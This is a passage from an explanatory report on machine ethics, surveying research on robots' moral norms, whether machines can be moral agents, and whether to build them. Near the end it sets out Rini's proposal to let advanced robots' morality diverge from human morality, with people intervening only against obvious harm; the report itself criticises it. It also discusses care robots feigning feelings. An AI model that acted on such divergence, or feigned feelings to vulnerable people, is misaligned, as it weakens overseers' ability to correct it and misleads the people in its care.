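A robot does well on the moral Turing test if it does what a human would do. This standard makes sense only if people want robots and humans to behave alike. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues examined this in *Sacrifice one for the good of many?* (2015), using dilemmas in which a human or a robot can save several people by sacrificing one. They found that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to make the sacrifice, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't.

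A later study by Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Scheutz, *AI in the sky*, complicates this. Participants considered a missile strike that could stop terrorists but might kill a child. They mostly thought that a human pilot and an artificial agent should make the same choice, but they still blamed the two differently. The difference in blame may therefore be more reliable than the difference in norms. Participants in both studies judged imagined machines, and people might react differently to a real robot that had just let someone die.

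People may blame the human and the robot differently because they can imagine what the human is going through. They may forgive a worker who can't bring herself to send a train towards one man, even if they think she should have. They might see a robot's inaction as a plain error if they believed it was only calculating, rather than frightened or torn.

Zhong and colleagues note that most guidance for ethical machines comes from how humans behave or ought to behave. They consider it an open question whether machines should copy humans or follow different guidelines. If people expect different choices from robots, they would sometimes think a robot that copied human choices perfectly had done the wrong thing. Such a robot would also copy human failings, such as giving less attention to a patient who complains a lot.

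"Human-like" morality is therefore a better goal if it refers to a robot's abilities rather than its choices. People already adjust their norms to a person's role. They expect a lifeguard to enter rough water but would tell a weak swimmer to stay out. A robot could have norms of its own and still need the abilities Malle describes, such as knowing which norms apply to it and explaining what it did. Malle and Scheutz want researchers to keep checking whether people accept robots with these abilities and find them suitable as social partners. These checks would show whether people find the robot's conduct acceptable, which a moral Turing test doesn't measure.

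But designers shouldn't simply give people whatever they expect from a robot. Suppose relatives would forgive a nurse who respected a competent patient's refusal, but would blame a robot for doing the same if the patient later became ill. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame would make the robot report every refusal. That might satisfy the relatives, but the patient would lose some of her right to decide.

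## Whether a robot could be a moral agent

A robot could do well on every test of its conduct without being a moral agent. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines a moral agent roughly as something that acts for moral reasons and can bear responsibility for what it does. Some existing robots do what morality requires in a few situations, but it makes no sense to blame them when they don't. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine without consciousness could ever act for a moral reason.

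### Good conduct, good reasons and blame

People often run together three claims about robots:

- A robot can act as morality requires.
- A robot can act for moral reasons.
- A robot can deserve blame.

Suppose a competent patient refuses a pill that would make her only slightly more comfortable, and the nurse doesn't give it to her. The nurse has done what morality requires. She also acted for a moral reason if she did it out of respect for the patient's decision, but not if she did it because her shift was ending, even though the patient is treated the same in both cases. If the nurse had forced the patient to take the pill, she would have deserved blame.

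The Andersons' NAO would also leave this patient alone, so its conduct is as good as the nurse's. It is much less clear whether the robot would do so out of respect for her, since it only compares numbers that stand for respect. If the robot pestered her, she would complain to the people who made it or put it there.

Someone can act for moral reasons without being fully responsible for their actions. A five-year-old may share a toy because her brother is sad, but few adults would hold her fully responsible if she refused.

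Definitions of moral agency often cover more than one of these claims. Kenneth Himma's definition, which Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, requires that an agent be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Himma also thinks a moral agent must be conscious.

### The argument from conscious experience

The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a detailed case for a requirement of this kind in *Moral zombies* (2021). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

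1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must understand what it means to hurt or help someone.
2. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can understand this.
3. Robots feel nothing.
4. Therefore robots cannot act for moral reasons.

She concludes that robots can't be morally responsible either, because responsibility depends on responding to moral reasons.

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary exact copy of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the weak, but would feel no joy at saving a life or guilt at taking one. Véliz imagines a zombie that steps off someone's foot when she asks it to move because it is hurting her. Because the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the person gave. Similarly, a robot may follow an instruction to offer help when someone's arms ache from carrying heavy shopping, but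 it doesn't care about the ache.

Véliz admits that she can't prove that robots feel nothing, but she can't prove it of rocks either, and she sees too little evidence that either has a mind. One NAO heard its own voice and worked out that it had not been muted, but this isn't evidence of a mind, since its proof required no feeling.

If Véliz is right that no machine could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without feelings, then Moor's explicit ethical agents must also be full ethical agents. That would make it much harder for a machine to qualify as explicit than Moor intended. He had in mind machines that represent principles and apply them, which the Andersons' robot does whether or not it understands what the principles are for.

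Jen Semler wrote the 2025 paper in reply to arguments like this one. She imagines philosophers helping to build a robot with every useful ability except consciousness, and asks what the robot would necessarily lack that a moral agent needs.

To be a moral agent, a robot would need to act intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. These often have no feeling attached. Someone who takes her passport to Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. The robot would also need moral concepts. It could not know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

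To be a moral agent, a robot would also have to respond to reasons. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it against the quick route, and let it change his decision. Feelings help people do this, but Semler argues that none of these steps requires feelings.

The hardest requirement is moral understanding. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion in a similar but different case. Semler adds that people often understand experiences they have never had. A man can't know first-hand what it is like to be a woman at work, but if that kept him from understanding why her experience matters morally, he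 would have too easy an excuse for ignoring it.

But the people in these examples have all felt something. Véliz already accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, as long as she has some idea of what pain is like. Semler acknowledges this and calls her own claim partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why only feeling could provide that understanding. This is a fair request, and her answers weaken the argument from consciousness, but they don't show that the robot she imagines is possible.

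Her defence gives little support to the view that existing robots are moral agents. The Bristol NAO represented harm as a distance from a marked table, and it could neither explain why the distance mattered nor apply the idea to a different kind of harm. It therefore lacks moral understanding by Hills's standard, so there is no need to settle the question of consciousness in its case. Language models do better by that standard, but whether they have moral competence or only imitate it is still disputed.

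### The argument from emotion

Véliz makes a related argument, following David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act morally and that people also need sentiments. On this view, a robot without sentiments has no moral motivation and doesn't value anything, even if it has a list of values with a number assigned to each.

The Andersons reply that people often behave badly because they act on strong feelings. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they say an ethical robot should not have emotions, but must recognise those of the people around it and deal with them properly. The philosopher Erica Neely, another co-author, adds that most ethical theories don't depend on feeling. Immanuel Kant's, for example, applies to any rational being.

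Semler makes the Andersons' point more precise by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. A robot might have only the first. Véliz points to psychopaths, who can be very intelligent and know what other people think is wrong, but feel no remorse or sympathy. She thinks they can't appreciate morality without these feelings. Semler answers that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that their other problems governing themselves may explain their behaviour.

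Robots may in principle be able to represent emotions without feeling them, but in practice they have done this poorly, as the DREAM autism project's trouble with facial expressions showed. Feelings also direct a person's attention, which the Andersons' reply does not address. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient's silence may go back to check on the patient before being able to say what is wrong. A robot without unease would need some other way to detect that the silence mattered.

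Even defenders of ethical robots disagree about whether a robot should display feelings it doesn't have. The Andersons consider it wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking that a robot has feelings for them. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher who contributed to the same paper, would let care robots mimic feelings. He contrasts them with a person who fakes friendliness to hide harmful intentions, and says that the robot's display isn't deception if ethical principles guide its behaviour. But even if the robot's principles were good, a lonely resident might falsely believe that it liked her.

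### The argument from responsibility

Sanjit Chakraborty, then a philosopher at Jadavpur University in Kolkata, asks almost exactly the question of this report in *Can humanoid robots be moral?* (2018). He answers no, mainly because of responsibility:

1. Morality requires responsibility, which comes from an agent's intentions and conscience and not only from its outward behaviour.
2. A humanoid robot carries out the programs that people have installed, without intentions or a conscience of its own.
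3. Therefore a humanoid robot is not responsible for what it does and cannot be moral.

He calls humanoid robots "docile automata" and says that nobody can blame or punish them for breaking the law. He also argues that a robot programmed to do only good would not be a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to do wrong.

Others have made similar points about punishment. Véliz says that locking up a robot would be only for show, since losing its freedom can't punish something that doesn't value it. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) likewise notes that a machine doesn't care about imprisonment or even disassembly. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons are not morally responsible for what they do.

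The most effective reply to Chakraborty's argument is that robots can't be blamed, but this doesn't stop them from behaving ethically. The Andersons, who take this position, say that robots lack the qualities that make humans responsible. They are glad of this because they don't want machines that can act unethically, and they want the blame to fall on the people who design and build them.

Semler would not concede even that much for every possible machine. She imagines a zombie that harms someone, admits that the act was wrong, explains why, and offers compensation. She sees no clear reason to excuse it just because it can't feel what its victim feels. Some forms of praise and punishment would be pointless, but it could still answer for the act. Today's robots can do very little of this. The Tufts NAO could explain why it refused an order, but if it injured someone, its owner or maker would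 have to pay compensation.

Some of Chakraborty's supporting arguments are out of date. He describes humanoid robots as non-linguistic and says they can't grasp the unspoken conditions attached to an ordinary promise. When a speaker accepts an invitation to a conference, for instance, both sides understand that a medical emergency would excuse him. Robots that run on language models can now converse, and the models are good at listing such conditions. But his point about conscience doesn't depend on those limits.

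The practical problem is deciding who should answer for the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that traditional accounts of responsibility describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences, and that technology complicates this. When a care robot gives bad advice, the designer, the care home and the nurse who set it up may each have contributed. Véliz fears that calling the robot a moral agent would let all of them avoid their share of the blame, and so encourage careless design.

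One solution is for the robot to reason on behalf of a particular person, who remains responsible. A disadvantage, according to *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, is that the robot may then put that person's interests before everyone else's. For example, a robot acting for a patient's daughter might favour what the daughter wants over what the patient wants.

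### Whether programming rules out agency

Véliz also says that people feel no moral outrage at algorithms because, given their design and input, the algorithms could not have acted otherwise. But people don't choose their genes or upbringing either, so if unchosen causes were enough to rule out moral agency, no person would be a moral agent. Neely observes that parents, teaching and early experience shape a person's moral code, and that something similar is likely to be true of advanced machines. Rosas thinks that biology has given humans both a bias towards themselves and a capacity for impartial morality.

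Véliz has a better version of the argument, which concerns whether an agent can question the aims it starts with. Her example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A human recruiter could decide that preying on these people was wrong and resign, but the software can't question its purpose. Even a program that can only play chess could shut itself off in protest if it came to think chess frivolous, but no chess program does.

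She wrote in 2021 that people can reprogram an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. This is no longer generally true as a description of behaviour. A language model will often change its answer when someone gives it a reason, and the much simpler Tufts NAO walked forward once a person had promised to catch it. But a model's moral verdict can also change when someone relabels the options, even though the new labels give it no reason to change. A robot that people can persuade is therefore only partly like a person who responds to reasons, because responding to reasons also requires resisting bad ones.

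### The argument that morality cannot be reduced to rules

Another objection applies to good conduct itself:

1. No set of rules captures morality so completely that someone without moral understanding could apply it correctly.
2. A robot can only follow rules or imitate the examples in its training.
3. Therefore a robot cannot reliably judge what is right.

Philosophers call the idea in the first step uncodifiability. Véliz gives the example of a robot with a rule against making people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. The rule would stop it from vaccinating children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but they would keep finding other cases, and the robot would still be following a substitute for morality. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a similar argument in 2015, that robots can't replicate moral judgement.

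The usual reply is that a machine doesn't need a complete set of written rules. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare morality with the board game Go. People struggle to state rules for expert play, yet programs have become experts. Semler adds that if morality can't be codified, that is a problem with one way of programming machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

In her 2017 Aeon essay *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Regina Rini describes a weakness in the comparison with Go. In Go, everybody can tell who won. When Google's program AlphaGo made a move that astonished experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the result showed that the move had been good. A moral decision has no such result to show whether a program that departs from human judgement has found something better or made a terrible mistake.

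The objection is strongest against a robot that has to handle anything that might happen. A robot with one narrow job will meet fewer exceptions, and its makers can program it to call a person when it meets an unfamiliar one. Rosas thinks a machine with a limited job doesn't need to reason about morality, because its programmers can work out the right responses in advance. This is probably true of a cash machine, but less so of a medicine robot, whose patients may refuse their medicine for reasons no programmer anticipated.

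### Programs designed to act for reasons

Some recent work tries to put moral reasons into a machine directly. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a program that learns by trial and error, together with a "moral judge" that corrects it. In the example, someone is drowning and the program does nothing. The judge works out which obligations applied and what reason supported each, then checks the action a against all of them:

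a ∈ T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ

T₁ contains the actions that comply with one obligation, T₂ contains those that comply with another, and so on. The symbol ∩ means the actions that are in every set, and ∈ means "is one of". Doing nothing isn't one of the actions that comply with the obligation to rescue, so the judge reports the missed obligation and the reason for it, that someone was drowning.

This differs from lowering a score because the program receives a reason it can apply again. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the approach into an agent that processes a hierarchy of reasons. The design is meant to avoid the assumption, made in many earlier designs, that one family of ethical theories is correct.

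Whether such a program acts for a moral reason depends on how the dispute about consciousness is resolved. When the program chooses, the danger to the swimmer counts in favour of a rescue, which is a large part of what Semler requires. For Véliz, the danger would be just another item on a list, because the program doesn't care whether the swimmer lives. The judge can also report only reasons that somebody has given it. The 2024 design assumes that its obligations never conflict and leaves inconsistent feedback for later research, so it doesn't address the conflicts that made the Andersons' problem hard.

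### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoided the question of consciousness in 2004 by defining agency in terms of what a system does. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An agent is a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without a direct prompt, and can adapt.
2. An agent is morally accountable for an action that causes moral good or evil if it is the source of that action.
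3. Some artificial systems meet both conditions.
4. Therefore some artificial systems are moral agents, even if they have no minds.

They called this "mind-less morality", and distinguished accountability from responsibility, which also requires the right intentions.

Véliz objects that a tornado also acts without human help, and nobody calls it an agent. This is a good objection to using independence as the only test, but Floridi and Sanders also require the ability to adapt, which a tornado lacks. Véliz's objection to accountability without responsibility is stronger. She argues that morality involves evaluating what agents do, so identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise or blame.

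Semler agrees that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, but she considers definitions like Floridi and Sanders's highly revisionary because they change the usual criteria. She tries to show that a machine could meet those criteria as they stand. Floridi and Sanders's definition is useful for tracing harm to its source. After an accident on a ward, for example, investigators need to find out which machine gave the wrong dose before they ask who is to blame. But meeting the definition doesn't mean that the machine had moral reasons or deserves blame.

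The table shows what each argument would establish if it succeeded.

| Argument | Acting as morality requires | Acting for moral reasons | Deserving blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots have no conscious experience | Still possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Robots have no emotions | Possible if they can recognise feelings in others | Impossible | Impossible |
| Robots can't answer for their acts or suffer punishment | Still possible | Left open | Impossible |
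| Robots can't question the aims people give them | Possible if the aims are good | Impossible | Impossible |
| Rules and training can't capture morality | Unreliable in new situations | Doubtful | Left open |
| Agency requires only interaction, autonomy and adaptability | Possible | Left open | Left open |

Even if most of the arguments against moral agency are right, a robot could still behave well. Only the argument about rules directly challenges that possibility, and engineers can partly answer it by limiting the tasks the robot does.

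### Whether anyone should build such robots

Even if robots can behave ethically without being full moral agents, it may be unwise to let them make moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the reasons machine ethicists give for their work and found them all weak. They defined an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral situations without human input at the time. They argued that nobody should develop such robots commercially until machine ethicists offered better reasons.

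Machine ethicists often say that robots that are moral agents are inevitable, because robots are entering hospitals and care homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that working in a morally charged setting is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog visits residents in a care home, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only advises the human operator who makes the decision.

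Another common reason for giving robots moral reasoning is that it would stop them from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as guards on lawnmowers, or by restricting where people use them, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is safety, they say, researchers should call the result a safe robot. They consider the word "moral" misleading because it may lead people to believe that the robot cares about them.

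Poulsen, Byford and their co-authors wrote their 2019 paper as a reply, although they don't all defend the same reasons. The philosopher Fabio Fossa gives the best example of why safety isn't enough. A patient who is physically very weak but has sound judgement decides to stop eating, and her care robot goes on feeding her without hurting her. The robot is perfectly safe, but many people would consider what it is doing seriously wrong.

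Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that a person should decide whether to feed her. That is probably right for a decision of this importance, but somebody would still have to program the robot to treat her refusal as a reason to stop and wait for that person. For less serious cases, Adam Poulsen proposes that the robot adapt to what its user values, but only as far as safety allows. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, but takes them back if she is about to hit something.

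Winfield, another co-author, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicitly ethical robots are not inevitable. He also doubts they would increase public trust. An older person might come to trust a care robot that could tell her what it would do if she forgot her medicine, but he thinks her trust would depend more on the robot's predictability than on its ethics. He considered the call to stop commercial development premature, because in 2019 the only explicitly ethical robots were a few laboratory prototypes.

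Language models have since made a ban on the commercial development of artificial moral agents harder to define. A company can connect a robot to a general-purpose model that accepts some requests and refuses others, without intending to build a moral agent. Models in the tests approved of taking away someone's crutches, so such a robot's moral decisions should be examined even if nobody has called it a moral machine.

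Formosa and Ryan make the most systematic case for building artificial moral agents, answering nine objections and defending seven reasons in favour. They set aside the question of consciousness and consider only robots that represent moral considerations explicitly. They distinguish robots limited to one domain from those that could handle almost any situation, and some objections apply to only one of these kinds. For example, critics worry that it would be wrong to use moral agents as servants. Formosa and Ryan see no problem with using a simple machine with one job this way, or a robot vacuum cleaner that isn't a moral agent at all. They would be more careful with a general-purpose humanoid, because treating it badly might encourage people to treat each other badly.

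Like the Andersons, they answer the objection that people disagree about ethics by pointing to widely accepted principles, such as those of medicine and war. They conclude that the debate should be about which kinds of moral machine suit which settings and purposes.

This is a better question than whether to build moral machines in general, and it makes some of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice easier to apply. On a staffed ward, a medicine robot can work like Corti and leave the decision to a nurse. In a private home at night, it may have to handle a refusal before anyone is available, so its makers need to give it a defensible response. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) note that neither side argues from a particular school of ethics, and they assess both from an Aristotelian point of view.

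### Whether robots should share human morality

Most participants in the debate assume that an ethical robot should follow human morality. Rini questions this assumption for future robots intelligent enough to make their own choices. She distinguishes two views of morality. On the "Celestial" view, which she finds in Plato and Kant, moral truths hold for any rational being. On the "Organic" view, which she traces from Aristotle through Hume and Charles Darwin, morality grows out of the nature of a particular kind of creature.

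If the Celestial view is correct, robots should do what is objectively right even when humans get it wrong. Rini imagines a driverless car taking two children to school when three others appear in the road. The car can avoid killing them only by swerving into a flooded ditch, where its passengers will almost certainly drown. A completely impartial car would swerve. The parents would be horrified, and Rini thinks people would switch off robots like this because they couldn't tell whether the robots were making moral progress or malfunctioning.

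The Organic view seems to allow engineers to make robots as much like humans as possible. But robots don't have children, grow old or die naturally, so human morality might not suit them. Rini imagines a robot asking why its makers gave it values that served their interests instead of its own. The honest answer would be that those values were useful and safe for humans, and she thinks the robot would suffer when it realised this.

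Rini proposes treating such robots roughly as parents treat teenagers. People would start them off with human norms, argue with them, and accept that the robots' morality may diverge from human morality as long as they can give reasons that humans can understand. People would intervene only to prevent obvious and immediate harm.

The proposal depends on robots being much more like persons than NAO is. Rini infers that such robots would suffer because they would reason as humans do, but if Semler is right, a machine could reason about morality without being able to suffer. The comparison with teenagers is also incomplete, because a teenager who leaves home becomes responsible for what she does, while people would remain responsible for a robot that couldn't be held to account. They would therefore have good reason to correct slow or hidden harm, which would go uncorrected under Rini's rule.

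### Using robots to improve people

Massimiliano Cappuccio, a philosopher at UNSW Canberra, and his colleagues propose leaving moral decisions to people and using robots to help them become better. UNSW's *To the future* describes this approach, which they call virtuous robotics. It draws on virtue ethics and aims to encourage qualities such as generosity, compassion and self-control. A robot might remind someone of a resolution to drink less or make them more aware of a habit, but they would remain responsible for their actions.

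Their example is Kasper, a child-sized humanoid designed to help children with autism and learning difficulties. It says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when a child touches it gently. Mari Velonaki, who directs UNSW's Creative Robotics Lab, stresses that Kasper doesn't replace a therapist, family or school.

Virtuous robotics avoids most of the arguments about moral agency, because Kasper doesn't have to understand pain to help a child learn that hitting hurts. But it brings back the problem of deception, because Kasper feels no pain. An adult could explain that the robot is pretending, as a parent does with a doll, but some children might then stop caring whether they hit it.

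Somebody also has to decide which habits count as virtues. An adult who asks a robot to help him quit smoking has chosen the goal himself, but a child using Kasper has not. An employer who used a robot to encourage "self-discipline" in staff might mainly want them to work longer hours.

There is still little evidence for the approach. Eduardo Sandoval, a robotics specialist on the team, believes that social robots are probably the second-best way to cultivate virtue, after human company. He says they do better than phone apps, but the only test of apps he mentions is his own experience with exercise and meditation programs. The home trial of Qrobot is a reason for caution, because children's engagement with the robot didn't carry over to people. To find out whether Kasper teaches kindness, researchers would have to observe how the children treat their classmates.
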